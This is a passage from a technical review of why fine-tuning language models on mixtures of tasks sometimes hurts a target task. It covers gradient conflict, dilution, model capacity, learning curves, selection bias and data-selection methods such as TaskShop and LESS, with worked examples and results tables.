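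Siboni and Rostami compared transfer in both directions for all 28 pairs of tasks and found a clear difference in 14. In three of these, one direction was clearly better than the average source and the other clearly worse. For two of the three, one direction was also a gain and the other a loss in absolute terms. In the third, critiques were 2.4 points worse than the average source for causal explanations, but the average source added 2.4 points, so including critiques made no difference.

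Earlier experiments had found lopsided transfer between separate datasets. Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, on up to 10,000 examples from one dataset at a time. Training on code raised its score on school mathematics problems from 9.8% to 19.2%, while training on mathematics lowered its score on code from 21.6% to 20.5%. The one-point drop, on about 2,000 test items, could easily be chance, so the safer conclusion is that training on code improved mathematics but training on mathematics had little effect on code.

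The contrast with sentiment classification was larger. Training on reviews from Flipkart, an Indian shopping site, raised the mathematics score by 4.8 points, while training on mathematics lowered the Flipkart score by 17.5 points. But these figures may depend heavily on the set-up. A model trained on Amazon reviews scored 13.0% on the mathematics problems in the main experiment and 3.3% in a later experiment about incorrect labels.

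Some of the losses probably come from giving the wrong kind of answer. After training on entailment, the model scored 5.9% on the Flipkart reviews. About 81% of those reviews are positive, so labeling every review positive would have scored far higher. A model that can still read a review but replies with the wrong kind of label would score this low.

Similarity in style or meaning was a poor predictor of which datasets helped. The entailment data closely resembled the mathematics data but did not help with mathematics, while the Flipkart reviews helped despite their very different style. Code improved school mathematics by 9.4 points, compared with 3.6 for a dataset of bare arithmetic. Krishna and colleagues suggest that answer length is part of the reason, since the code answers were closer in length to worked solutions than the short arithmetic answers were.

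Even a full description of the task may not identify a good source. When Krishna and colleagues rebalanced the Flipkart data so that half the reviews were negative instead of about a fifth, the trained model's score on film reviews fell from 77.2% to 57.8%, although the task and the website were the same.

In *Donors and Recipients*, Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of experiment on nine models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used four multiple-choice benchmarks in 11 languages and trained on one benchmark in one language at a time, with at most 300 examples per source. The table shows the average changes in points when the source and target were different benchmarks in the same language.

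| Benchmark | Effect on the other three as a source | Effect of the other three on it |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | +1.11 | +0.03 |
| Global-MMLU (general knowledge) | +0.03 | +2.78 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | +0.92 | +0.52 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +1.17 | −0.10 |

Training on any of the other benchmarks improved results on Global-MMLU, but training on Global-MMLU barely improved results on the others. TruthfulQA showed roughly the reverse pattern. Training on it may have helped more on other benchmarks because its models learned to produce the whole question and answer, while the other models learned to produce only the answer's letter.

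The average gain across these pairs was 0.8 points, but 11.4% of them lost at least a point. The third premise therefore also fails here, because some pairs were harmful even though the average effect was positive.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues recommend training on the target task, in another language if necessary. Scores on TruthfulQA rose 3.9 points after training on its versions in other languages. But Global-MMLU scores rose only 0.7 points that way, compared with 2.8 from training on different benchmarks in the same language, and in more than a fifth of the cases they fell by a point or more.

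Their statistical analysis does not necessarily contradict Siboni and Rostami, because the two measure source effects differently. For transfer between benchmarks in the same language, the target accounted for 49% of the variance and the source for only 2%. The 2% measures whether a source is good or bad for all targets alike. A source that helps one target and hurts another adds little to it, and its effects end up mostly in the 41% that the analysis left unexplained. Siboni and Rostami fitted a separate set of source effects for each target, so their 0.77 includes these differences.

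The two studies reach different conclusions about whether effects carry over between models. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found little consistency across their nine models in which targets gained most from a given source. Chance may explain much of this inconsistency, since most of the effects were around a point or less and each test had only 400 questions. Siboni and Rostami's largest effects, which were close to ten points on about 2,000 questions per target, were the ones that stayed the same across models.

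## What happens during training: conflicting gradients, shared budget and limited capacity

A developer can measure which sources hurt a target without learning why. Researchers have proposed three general mechanisms. The tasks may pull the model's weights in opposite directions, an added task may displace examples that the target needed, or the model may be too small for all the tasks. A different training algorithm might help with the first problem, more data with the second, and a larger model with the third.

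### Conflicting gradients

A model's loss on a task measures how badly it predicts the task's outputs. The gradient of the loss contains one number for each weight, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. Training takes a small step against the gradient, so the loss falls. If *a* is task A's gradient and the step goes against some vector *d*, then for small steps

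drop in A's loss ≈ *η* (*a* · *d*)

where *η* is the step size. The dot product *a* · *d* multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. If *d* is task B's gradient and the dot product is negative, a step that helps B raises A's loss. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two such gradients conflicting.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and task A's gradient is (3, 1) while task B's is (−2, 1). The dot product is 3 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = −5, so the gradients conflict. They push the second weight in the same direction but the first in opposite directions. The table gives the progress on each task, in units of *η*, for four possible steps.

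| Step against | Vector | Progress on A | Progress on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's gradient | (3, 1) | 10 | −5 |
| B's gradient | (−2, 1) | −5 | 5 |
| Average of the two | (0.5, 1) | 2.5 | 0 |
| Average after gradient surgery | (0.25, 1.75) | 2.5 | 1.25 |

Ordinary training on equal parts of both tasks averages their gradients. This produces a quarter of the progress on A that training on A alone would, and no progress on B.

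Gradient surgery, the method that Yu and colleagues propose, removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

*a*′ = *a* − (*a* · *b* / *b* · *b*) *b* = (3, 1) + (−2, 1) = (1, 2)

*b*′ = *b* − (*a* · *b* / *a* · *a*) *a* = (−2, 1) + 0.5 × (3, 1) = (−0.5, 1.5)

Averaging these gives the last row of the table. B now also makes a quarter of the progress it would make alone, and A loses nothing. With more than two tasks, the method repeats the removal for every conflicting pair in random order. It does not change gradients that do not conflict.

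However, 0.75*a* + *b* gives the same step, so surgery in this example is equivalent to giving B somewhat more weight than A and taking a larger step, which ordinary training could also do.

Yu and colleagues expect conflicting gradients to cause harm when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss has high curvature, meaning that its slope changes quickly during a step. The task with the larger gradient then improves less than expected from its slope, and the other task gets worse by more than expected. They don't regard conflict alone as harmful, because the average gradient is still the right direction for lowering the total loss. They report that gradient surgery raised performance by more than 30 percentage points in one multi-task reinforcement-learning problem.

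### Surgery against a weighted average

Later comparisons found no such advantage. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained models to translate from English into two languages at once, such as French and Chinese. They first used ordinary training and varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%, which gave them a curve of the best available trade-offs between the two languages. They then tried gradient surgery and several related methods. Every result for French and Chinese fell on the curve, so ordinary training with the right share of French examples would have done as well. For most of these methods, the task weights barely changed during training.

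Ordinary training did better than the special methods on French and Romanian. Romanian had only about 610,000 training examples, while French had 41 million. A split of roughly 30 to 70 gave the best test results on both languages. The special methods settled near equal weights and did significantly worse.

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, using an even simpler baseline, the plain sum of the task losses. No specialized method consistently beat this baseline in image classification or reinforcement learning when it used standard techniques against overfitting. Kurin and colleagues suggest that gradient surgery and similar methods also work mostly by reducing overfitting.

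Poor tuning may explain some of the earlier gains. When Xin and colleagues simulated searches over only three learning rates, the best score varied six to seven times as much between searches as between repeated runs with the same settings. A new method can therefore seem better because its baseline was tuned with an unlucky set of learning rates. But neither study tested instruction tuning of a large pretrained model, where the result could differ.

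### Does conflict predict harm?

If gradient conflict caused most negative transfer, tasks with more conflict should suffer more. Mueller, Andrews and Dredze (2022) tested this on T5 in *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?* They compared the usual version, which writes every answer as text and shares all its weights across tasks, with a version that has a separate output layer or decoder for each task. Gradients conflicted to a similar degree in the part of the model common to both versions.

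The next table gives average scores on two collections of language tasks. (They are recalculated from the scores on individual tasks, because three of the paper's four averages for single-task training don't match those scores. The paper reports a loss of nearly 2.5% on GLUE for both versions.)

| Collection | Version | One model per task | One model for all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | Separate outputs | 77.1 | 76.2 |
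| GLUE | All weights shared | 74.5 | 75.6 |
| DecaNLP | Separate outputs | 57.3 | 59.0 |
| DecaNLP | All weights shared | 56.1 | 60.4 |

Sharing all the weights did not make multi-task training more harmful. A second experiment removed the short prefix that normally identifies the task in T5's input. The gradients then conflicted slightly less towards the end of training, but the GLUE average fell from 75.6 to 69.7, presumably because the model often could not tell which task it was supposed to do. Accuracy also fell when several tasks used the same answer labels, with no visible change in conflict. Confusion between tasks can therefore lower scores without increasing gradient conflict.

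In *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) trained networks on image-classification tasks, combining each with one to 19 other randomly chosen tasks. More gradient conflict went with worse values on several measures of training, such as how sharply the loss curves around the solution, but it had almost no relation to accuracy on new images. For one target task, recognizing kinds of fish, the combination with the most conflict gave the highest accuracy.

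They also compared models with equal training loss. Models trained with a helpful second task did better on new images than single-task models, and models trained with a harmful one did worse. These gaps appeared early in training and often lasted until the end. The harm therefore can't come only from a failure to fit the training examples, the problem gradient surgery addresses. Some disagreement between gradients may be necessary, since a model would learn nothing new from a second task whose gradients always matched those of the first.

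The dot product can also be wrong about a single step, because it ignores curvature. Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Harnessing Transference in Multi-Task Learning*, measured the effect of a step directly. They took a step for task *i* and calculated

1 − (loss on task *j* after the step) / (loss on task *j* before it)

The effect of a training step on task *j* can be measured as the fraction by which the step lowers that task's loss. A fall from 2.0 to 1.9 gives 0.05, and a negative value means that the step hurt the task. This fraction is approximately the step size times the dot product of the step's gradient and task *j*'s gradient, divided by task *j*'s loss. In a test with two overlapping pictures of clothing, a step using only the left picture's gradient sometimes lowered the total loss more than a step using both gradients. The loss curved sharply in the direction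 of the right picture's gradient, so including that gradient made the step less effective.

Gradients are more useful for estimating the outcome of a whole training run. Li, Sharma and Zhang (2024), in *Scalable Multitask Learning Using Gradient-based Estimation of Task Affinity*, train one model on all the tasks, then use its gradients to estimate how it would perform after fine-tuning on any subset, without doing the fine-tuning. Their estimates were within 2.7% of the true values and took about 3% of the computation. This works because fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so a straight-line approximation around the starting point remains accurate.

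### Interference between consecutive steps

Two updates can also interfere when their gradients are aligned at the start, meaning that their dot product is positive. In *One Step, One Lead*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in reinforcement learning with Qwen3-4B. They made one update on mathematics, then one on chat, and measured how much the chat update raised the loss on a separate set of mathematics answers. The gradients were aligned in nine of 16 replicates with different prompts, but in some of those nine the chat update still raised the loss substantially.

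The paper's alternative measure is called backtracking. If the mathematics update makes a word less likely in a mathematics answer and the chat update makes it more likely again, the second update has partly undone the first. Backtracking multiplies the size of the fall by the size of the rise and averages the product over all words.

| Measure | Rank correlation with damage |
|---|---|
| Conflict between whole gradients | −0.19 |
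| Conflict within parts of the network | −0.22 |
| Backtracking | 0.40 |

If conflict predicted damage, the first two correlations would be clearly positive. The third is positive but imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.69. These correlations come from an appendix that describes 32 replicates, not 16. Each update used only two prompts and changed only the last layers of the network, about 2.5% of its weights. The experiment is good evidence that aligned gradients don't guarantee safety, but weak evidence about how much of the damage in a full training run comes from backtracking.

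Lin and colleagues also built a training method on this idea. Each step gives one domain more weight than the others. Within that domain, it discourages the model from making words more likely if the previous step made them less likely. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 on mathematics, code, instruction following and chat. Its average score was 0.428 before training, 0.430 after ordinary joint training and 0.482 with the new method. Ordinary training lowered the code score from 0.331 to 0.260, while the new method raised it to 0.453.

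On an 8-billion-parameter model, the method reached 0.374, compared with 0.351 for ordinary training. But a standard penalty for moving too far from the starting model reached 0.370, so most of the gain was possible without measuring backtracking. A version of gradient surgery that works on separate parts of the network beat ordinary training on the larger model but did worse on the smaller one. When the researchers kept the correction for backtracking but weighted all domains equally, the score fell to 0.182, below the untrained model's 0.224, so the correction depends on the weighting. Neither this result nor the penalty's score shows that backtracking was the main problem.

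*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence of interference. It identified the parts of a model that two tasks both rely on and froze them while fine-tuning on the first task. This improved performance on the second task by 2% to 84% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, for every model and pair of tasks. Freezing any part of a network limits how much training can change it, so a fair test of the interference explanation also has to freeze an equal number of parts that the tasks don't share.

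### A shared budget

An added task can lower accuracy on the target task through dilution, even if it doesn't interfere with anything. Under a fixed training budget, its examples replace examples from other tasks, and the target loses any benefit those would have provided.

Suppose *m* examples of one source task raise accuracy on the target task by 10 × (1 − e^(−*m*/2,000)) points. The developer then adds tasks that have no effect on the target and divides the budget equally among all the tasks.

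| Harmless tasks added | Gain with 6,000 examples in total | Gain with 60,000 examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 7.8 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| 7 | 3.1 | 9.8 |

With the smaller budget, adding seven harmless tasks removes two-thirds of the target's gain. With the larger budget, the target loses almost nothing, because the mixture still contains more examples of the useful task than necessary. If dilution causes the loss, broad mixtures should catch up as the budget grows, which fits Jung and Jung's finding that mixing more tasks worked better with larger datasets. Losses from true interference need not shrink with a larger budget.

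Separating the two requires three training runs. These scores are again invented.

| Run | Useful examples | Added examples | Target score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful task, full budget | 6,000 | 0 | 64 |
| Useful task, half the budget | 3,000 | 0 | 60 |
| Mixture | 3,000 | 3,000 | 58 |

The mixture scores six points lower than the useful task alone. Four of those points are lost to dilution, since halving the useful examples lowers the score by that much even when nothing replaces them. The other two are lost to interference, because the model does worse with the added examples than without them. If the mixture had scored 61, the added task would have helped slightly but still been a poor use of the training budget.

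The comparison isn't perfect, because the mixture run makes twice as many updates as the half-budget run, and a longer run can help or hurt regardless of what the examples contain. Researchers can check this by training on the 3,000 useful examples a second time, although repeated examples aren't equivalent to new ones.

Aribandi and colleagues used a design close to this one, comparing paired task families at equal data and at equal computation. In at least 17 of their 56 cases, performance on the target family fell only at equal computation, which suggests the cause was dilution rather than damage by the partner.

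*How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data Composition* (2023) kept the amount of mathematics or programming data fixed while increasing the general data from 1/256 of a full set to all of it. Mathematics results hardly changed, so any loss in mathematics under a fixed budget would come from having less mathematics data rather than from interference by the general data. Programming results, however, did depend on the proportion of general data. The paper suggests that mathematics is too different from the general data for the two to conflict, while programming has more in common with it.

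### Limited capacity

Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, worked out the role of a model's size in a case simple enough for exact mathematics. A shared part *B* reduces each input to *r* numbers, and each task *i* has its own output layer *A*ᵢ that turns those numbers into an answer. Training minimizes the total squared error over *k* tasks:

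Σ ‖*X*ᵢ*BA*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ‖²

Here *X*ᵢ contains the inputs for task *i* and *y*ᵢ the correct answers. They prove that if *r* is at least *k*, there is a best solution in which each task has the same model it would have if trained alone, so the tasks neither hurt nor help one another.

For example, suppose that inputs consist of two unrelated numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which vary equally. The answer to task A is *x*₁ and the answer to task B is *x*₂. If the shared part can pass on two numbers, it can solve both tasks. If it can pass on only one, it can't fully solve both. Passing on *x*₁ solves A but is useless for B, while passing on *x*₁ + *x*₂ explains half of the variation in each answer.

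A small shared part helps when the tasks need nearly the same thing, because examples from both tasks then help the model find the one number that matters. This is useful if one task has few examples. With a larger shared part, the model might learn that task from that task's examples alone and overfit them. In this simple case, increasing the capacity can remove the benefit of multi-task training along with the harm.

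Similar tasks can still interfere if their inputs differ. Wu and colleagues constructed two source tasks that followed the same rule, nearly identical to the target task's. The source whose inputs varied in the same way as the target's helped, while the one whose inputs varied mostly in different directions hurt the target until that source had many examples. With few examples, it gave the model a poor estimate of the parts of the rule that the target depended on.

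It is less certain that interference shrinks as language models grow. Wei and colleagues tentatively suggested that fine-tuning harmed the smaller FLAN models because of their limited capacity. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) argues that updates for different tasks interfere less in a larger model, so it can retain some trace of the few examples it sees of a rare task and eventually learn it. This would matter most in mixtures of hundreds of tasks, where each task appears only occasionally.

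When Xin and colleagues made their translation model four times as deep, both languages improved at every weighting. The deeper model trained slightly faster than the original did with one of the special methods (5.5 steps per second against 4.8), so the extra size was a better use of computing power than that method. But a larger model trained on a single language would probably improve too. To show that interference shrinks as models grow, researchers would have to compare joint and separate training at every size and see whether the gap narrows. Longpre and colleagues' results come closer to showing this, because performance on familiar tasks fell less in larger models once training included more than about 200 tasks.

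There is also clear evidence that increasing model size doesn't remove every conflict between tasks. Critiques lowered multi-hop accuracy by almost ten points in Siboni and Rostami's largest model, which had 32 billion parameters. A model that large is unlikely to have lacked the capacity for eight kinds of question about 110 papers.

### Learning curves: when help turns into harm

The same source can help a target that has little data and hurt one that has plenty. A learning curve, which plots a model's score against the number of target examples, shows how. Millinghoffer, Bolgár and Antal (2026), in *Characterization of Transfer Using Multi-task Learning Curves*, use curves of the form

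score = *c* − e^(*b* − *an*)

where *n* is the number of target examples, *c* is the highest score the model can approach, *a* determines how quickly it gets there and *b* determines how far below *c* it starts. Training on other tasks can change any of these.

Suppose that a model trained on the target alone scores 90 − 40e^(−*n*/1,000), and that adding a source changes this to 86 − 20e^(−*n*/1,000).

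| Target examples | Target alone | With the source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 66.0 |
| 500 | 65.7 | 73.9 |
| 1,000 | 75.3 | 78.6 |
| 1,609 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| 3,000 | 88.0 | 85.0 |
| 5,000 | 89.7 | 85.9 |

The source halves the initial distance from the limit, which has the same effect as about 693 extra target examples. But it also lowers the limit by four points, perhaps because the model settles on a compromise between the two tasks. Beyond 1,609 target examples, the loss from the lower limit exceeds the gain from the better start. Someone would therefore keep the source after testing it with 500 target examples but drop it after testing it with 5,000.

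Wu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect a lower limit on the target task's error, even when the source task has plenty of data. They derive an upper bound on the error in that case. Part of the bound depends only on how much the two tasks differ, so collecting more source examples does not reduce that part.

Millinghoffer and colleagues fitted their curves to 244 drug-research tasks, not to language models. Each task was to predict whether a chemical compound acts on a particular protein. Training on all the tasks together significantly improved one common measure of accuracy on 137 of them. Changes in the limit *c* correlated with changes in accuracy at 0.51, while changes in *a* showed almost no correlation. But these comparisons used nearly all the available data, which is where the limit naturally matters most. The paper doesn't report how often a source helped at first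 and hurt later, so it offers a way to look for such crossings more than evidence that they are common.

For language models, the evidence is indirect. The 2023 study of fine-tuning data found conflicts between abilities when data was plentiful. The GLUE results of Mueller and colleagues also fit the pattern fairly well. In both versions of T5, joint training lowered scores on the three tasks with more than 100,000 training examples each and raised them on the two smallest, RTE and MRPC, which have fewer than 4,000 each. But for each of these small tasks, GLUE also includes a much larger task that tests nearly the same skill, entailment for RTE and paraphrase for MRPC. CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, is also small but has no related larger task, and its score fell in both versions. Joint training may therefore help tasks with little data only when the mixture includes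 a related task.

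## What "well chosen" means: hindsight, similarity and measured transfer

Researchers have picked narrow sets of training tasks by how well models trained on them scored on the test itself, by how closely the tasks resemble the target, and by small training runs that measure how much each source helps. Picking by test score shows that a good narrow set exists, but not that a developer could have found it beforehand.

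### One task against all of T0's

The best-known result in favour of narrow training relied on test scores. In *Exploring the Benefits of Training Expert Language Models over Instruction Tuning*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained 296 experts. Each expert was a small add-on, fine-tuned on a single task, to the same frozen 3-billion-parameter T5. They counted each prompt wording as a separate task, so the 296 tasks came from only 36 datasets. They compared the experts with T0-3B, the 3-billion-parameter version of T0, which had been trained on a mixture of nearly the same datasets.

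On 11 held-out datasets, seven of the 296 experts had a higher mean accuracy than T0-3B. The best had trained on one wording of Cosmos QA, a set of multiple-choice questions that need common sense. It scored 54.63, against 51.43 for T0-3B. The table groups the 11 datasets by kind. Its last column shows the accuracy if the best expert were chosen for each dataset.

| Kind of test | Tests | T0-3B | Cosmos QA expert | Best expert for each test |
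|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 5 | 42.3 | 41.6 | 52.5 |
| Sentence and story completion | 3 | 62.4 | 76.8 | 81.8 |
| Pronoun resolution | 2 | 58.0 | 56.8 | 65.1 |
| Word meaning | 1 | 51.3 | 49.0 | 58.9 |
| All | 11 | 51.4 | 54.6 | 63.4 |

The expert leads T0 only because of the three completion tests. On the other eight tests it trailed by a point on average, including by 11 points on RTE, an entailment test, and by 8 on WSC, which tests what a pronoun refers to. T0 was unusually weak on one of the completion tests, HellaSwag, and Sanh and colleagues had found that T0 did much better on it without instructions.

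T0-3B had also trained on Cosmos QA, so the expert did not have access to a better task. Their training methods differed, though, because T0's developers changed all of the model's weights, while the expert used an add-on. When Jang and colleagues changed all of the weights to train a model on Cosmos QA, using all of the task's wordings, it scored 53.48, still two points above T0-3B. The add-on therefore can't be the main reason for the expert's lead.

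On eight tests that ask for written text, an expert trained to summarize dialogues did best, ahead of the Cosmos QA expert. It scored 44.81, against 37.98 for T0-3B, but three-quarters of that lead comes from a single test based on Twitter posts. On the 11 original datasets, the same expert scored 9 points below T0-3B.

### The best of 300 candidates

Because of selection bias, the Cosmos QA expert's score probably overstates how good it is, as with the best of the web-table sets. Suppose that 300 experts have the same true accuracy, and that each measured score differs from it by a random error with standard deviation *σ* (the standard error of the score). The highest of the 300 scores will be about 2.9*σ* above the true accuracy on average. If *σ* is one point and every expert's true accuracy is 51, the highest score will be about 54.

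The exaggeration grows slowly with the number of candidates, from about 1.5*σ* for ten to about 2.4*σ* for 70, the number of narrow sets in Chan and colleagues' web-table study.

Real candidates are not equally good, which makes the problem smaller. If their true accuracies are also normally distributed, with standard deviation *τ*, the winner of 300 is overstated by about

2.9*σ*² / √(*σ*² + *τ*²)

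With *σ* at one point, this gives a bias of 2.0 points when *τ* is 1 and 0.9 points when *τ* is 3. Jang and colleagues' experts clearly differed. Three commonsense datasets, Cosmos QA, Social IQa and DREAM, ranked high both for the add-ons and for the models with all weights trained, which is unlikely to happen by chance alone. The bias in the 3.2-point lead is therefore probably well below 2.9 standard errors, but some of the lead is probably luck.

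The usual remedy for selection bias is to retest the winner on data that played no part in choosing it. Jang and colleagues ran the Cosmos QA expert on 13 BIG-bench tasks, where it averaged 48.13 against 46.84 for T0-3B. They had already chosen the expert, so selection bias does not affect this comparison.

It is only a partial check, though, because 13 tests are too few to establish such a small lead. The expert scored higher on six of them, one by just 0.04 points, and lower on seven. It led by 16.6 points on one test, on knowledge of Hinduism, and without that test the two models would be practically level. If we treat the 13 tests as a random sample of possible tests, the average lead of 1.3 points has a standard error of about 2.6, so the result is consistent with either a modest advantage or none.

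The score of 63.4 for a perfect choice is probably exaggerated even more. It is higher than the 60.8 that the 11-billion-parameter T0 scored, but it comes from taking the best of 296 scores separately on each of 11 tests, and each of these scores is noisier than an average over all 11. No real method of choosing could be sure of reaching it.

### Finding an expert by resemblance

Jang and colleagues also tried to choose an expert without looking at test scores. They stored 100 training examples for each expert and used a separate model to turn each example into a list of numbers representing its meaning. For a new target task, they took 32 inputs, without answers, and found the closest stored example to each. They then used the expert whose examples were matched most often.

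This automatic retrieval averaged 53.48 on the 11 datasets, two points above T0-3B and about one below the Cosmos QA expert. On the eight writing tests it averaged 32.61, more than five points below T0-3B.

Retrieval was far more successful when one of the experts had trained on the target task. It found an expert from the right dataset for 280 of the 296 tasks, and averaged 57.70 on them against 47.30 for T0-3B. So similarity is reliable for recognizing a familiar task, but much less so for predicting what will help with a new one.

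### A map of measured transfer

In *TASKWEB*, Kim, Asai and colleagues (2023) measured transfer directly between pairs of 22 language tasks. For each pair, they fine-tuned a model on the full source dataset and then on 1,000 examples of the target. They compared it with a model fine-tuned only on those 1,000 examples. With seven combinations of model and training method and eight repetitions of each, this took about 25,000 runs.

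The score for a source and a target combines the average relative gain from the source, written as a fraction, with the share of repetitions in which the source helped at all. Including this share favours sources that help consistently over those that occasionally help a lot.

Some results match intuition. Training on Cosmos QA helped with Social IQa, another set of commonsense questions, while training on pairs of duplicate questions hurt Cosmos QA. But Social IQa also helped with entailment, which looks quite different. Only 97 of the 210 task pairs had effects with the same sign in both directions.

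If task A helped task B and B helped task C, then A usually helped C as well. The probability of this rose from 88% to 97% as Kim and colleagues raised the minimum score for the first two transfers from 0.01 to 0.04.

They used this pattern to build TaskShop, a method for a new target *t* that has no measured scores, only up to 32 examples. It rates a source *s* by going through every other task *p* on the map:

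score(*s*, *t*) = *λ* · average over *p* of [*T*(*s*→*p*) + *F*(*p*→*t*)] / 2 + (1 − *λ*) · *F*(*s*→*t*)

Here *T* is measured transfer, *F* is an estimate based on resemblance, such as one from Jang and colleagues' retrieval method, and *λ* sets the balance between the two parts.

Because the formula adds the two links of each path instead of multiplying them, the average of *F*(*p*→*t*) has almost no effect on the ranking. Its value is nearly the same for every source, differing only because each source is left out of its own average. The ranking therefore depends on how much a source helps other tasks in general and how closely it resembles the target. Social IQa helps with many tasks, so it appears in the top five for all nine targets that Kim and colleagues list.

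### How many chosen sources are enough?

Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter T5 on the sources that TaskShop ranked highest, and tested it on the 11 datasets from Jang and colleagues' study. Every source supplied 2,000 examples. The last column gives averages recalculated without WSC.

| Sources | Training examples | Mean accuracy | Mean without WSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 2,000 | 54.3 | 56.1 |
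| Top 3 | 6,000 | 59.0 | 59.4 |
| Top 5 | 10,000 | 60.7 | 60.8 |
| Top 10 | 20,000 | 59.4 | 59.4 |
| All 21 | 42,000 | 58.2 | 59.5 |

The total amount of data grows with the number of sources, so the low score for one source may be partly due to having only 2,000 examples. In a separate run with 10,000 examples of one similar task, picked by hand for each target, the model scored 57.3.

Performance declined when sources were added beyond the top five, even though those five kept all their examples, so a shortage of useful examples can't be the cause. The added tasks must have done some harm, or at least made the training less suited to these targets.

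More than half of the five-source mixture's 2.5-point lead over the full mixture comes from WSC, where it scored 59.4 against 44.4. Without WSC, the lead shrinks to 1.3 points. Two other models in the study both scored exactly 36.54 on WSC, which suggests that each gave the same answer to every question. Much of the WSC gap may therefore reflect a change in which answer the model prefers, as with GPT-2's gains from web tables.

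The mixture of all 21 sources also beat T0-3B, scoring 58.2 against 52.9, although T0-3B had trained on millions of examples. A narrow set that beats T0-3B may therefore still lose to another broad mixture. Jang and colleagues' Cosmos QA expert, for instance, would probably have lost to this one.

One reason for the gap is that Kim and colleagues removed only the target dataset from the mixture and kept related ones. A model they tested on RTE had trained on several other entailment datasets, while T0-3B had trained on none. T0-3B therefore poorly represents broad training whenever the narrow set can include datasets closely related to the target.

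### A narrow set chosen badly

Kim and colleagues also trained on five sources picked at random and on the five that TaskShop ranked lowest, keeping the total at 10,000 examples. The random sets averaged 50.5 and the lowest-ranked set 47.1, both far below the 58.2 for all 21 sources, so using fewer tasks did not help by itself.

Choosing tasks by similarity alone was not enough either. Five sources found by Jang and colleagues' retrieval method averaged 56.6 and the single hand-picked similar task averaged 57.3, both below the full mixture. Asking a language model which tasks were similar gave 58.9, slightly above the mixture. Siboni and Rostami likewise found that choosing by similarity could miss most of the gain available from choosing by measured effects.

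Measuring transfer to the target directly gave 60.9, only 0.2 points better than TaskShop, which estimated transfer without any measured scores for the target. This is encouraging for developers who can't make new measurements. But the targets and sources all belonged to the same small group of well-known tasks, so TaskShop's estimates may be less useful for a new kind of target.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the five best sources one at a time with the five worst. Accuracy fell overall on all four targets they tried, but not at every step. On HellaSwag, one replacement raised accuracy. As in Padmakumar and colleagues' experiments, a source's effect depended partly on the other sources in the mix, and a map of pairs can't capture that.

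### LESS: selecting single examples

A task can contain both useful and useless examples for a given target. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, therefore select single examples from a large pool and ignore which task they came from. Their method compares gradients and has five steps:

1. Fine-tune a small add-on to the model on a random 5% of the pool, and save a copy after each of four passes through these examples.
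2. For every example in the pool, calculate how training on it would change the add-on's weights, and compress the result to 8,192 numbers.
3. Calculate the gradients for a few solved examples of the target in the same way, and average them within each subtask.
4. Score each pool example by how well its change to the weights matches what the target needs.
5. Train the final model on the 5% of the pool with the highest scores.

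The score in the fourth step is

score(*z*, *t*) = Σᵢ *η*ᵢ cos(*g*ᵢ(*t*), *u*ᵢ(*z*))

where *i* runs over the four saved copies, *η*ᵢ is the average learning rate in that pass, *g*ᵢ(*t*) is the target's gradient and *u*ᵢ(*z*) is the change that example *z* would cause. The cosine is the dot product divided by the lengths of the two vectors. A plain dot product would favour examples with short answers, because their gradients tend to be larger. If the target has several subtasks, an example keeps its best score on any of them.

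For a Bengali question about a given passage, methods based on wording or on a model's internal representations chose other Bengali examples, including hate-speech detection. LESS chose an English example that also asked for an answer from a given passage, apparently because the type of task matched.

Xia and colleagues selected from about 270,000 instruction examples and tested three models. The targets were MMLU; TyDiQA, a set of questions in nine languages; and BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. The table shows averages over the three targets.

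| Model | Full pool | Random 5% | LESS 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 49.6 | 46.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 53.2 | 51.1 | 53.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 57.0 | 57.1 | 59.4 |

LESS beat random selection in all nine cases, by 0.6 points in one and by more than a point in the other eight. It beat the full pool in five. Its average advantage over the full pool comes entirely from Mistral, for which a random 5% already did as well as the full pool. For the two Llama models, the selected examples did about as well as a pool 20 times as large. That saves a lot of training, but it is weak evidence that the discarded examples were harmful.

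The method needs solved examples of the target, from 9 for TyDiQA to 285 for MMLU. Training on those examples alone gave much worse results. Calculating the gradients for the pool took 48 hours on one A100 data-centre chip, after which selecting examples for a new target took less than a minute.

Xia and colleagues point out two weaknesses in the method. It gives two identical examples the same high score, although the second adds little. It also selects examples that lower the loss on the target, but lowering the loss does not always raise accuracy.

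### A controlled test of selectors

Selection methods differ in how they represent examples and in how they use those representations to pick examples, so comparing two whole methods can't show which part matters. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) studied the two parts separately in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*. They compared the gradients from LESS with two representations that take less compute, one from the language model's internal activity and one from a separate model of sentence meaning.

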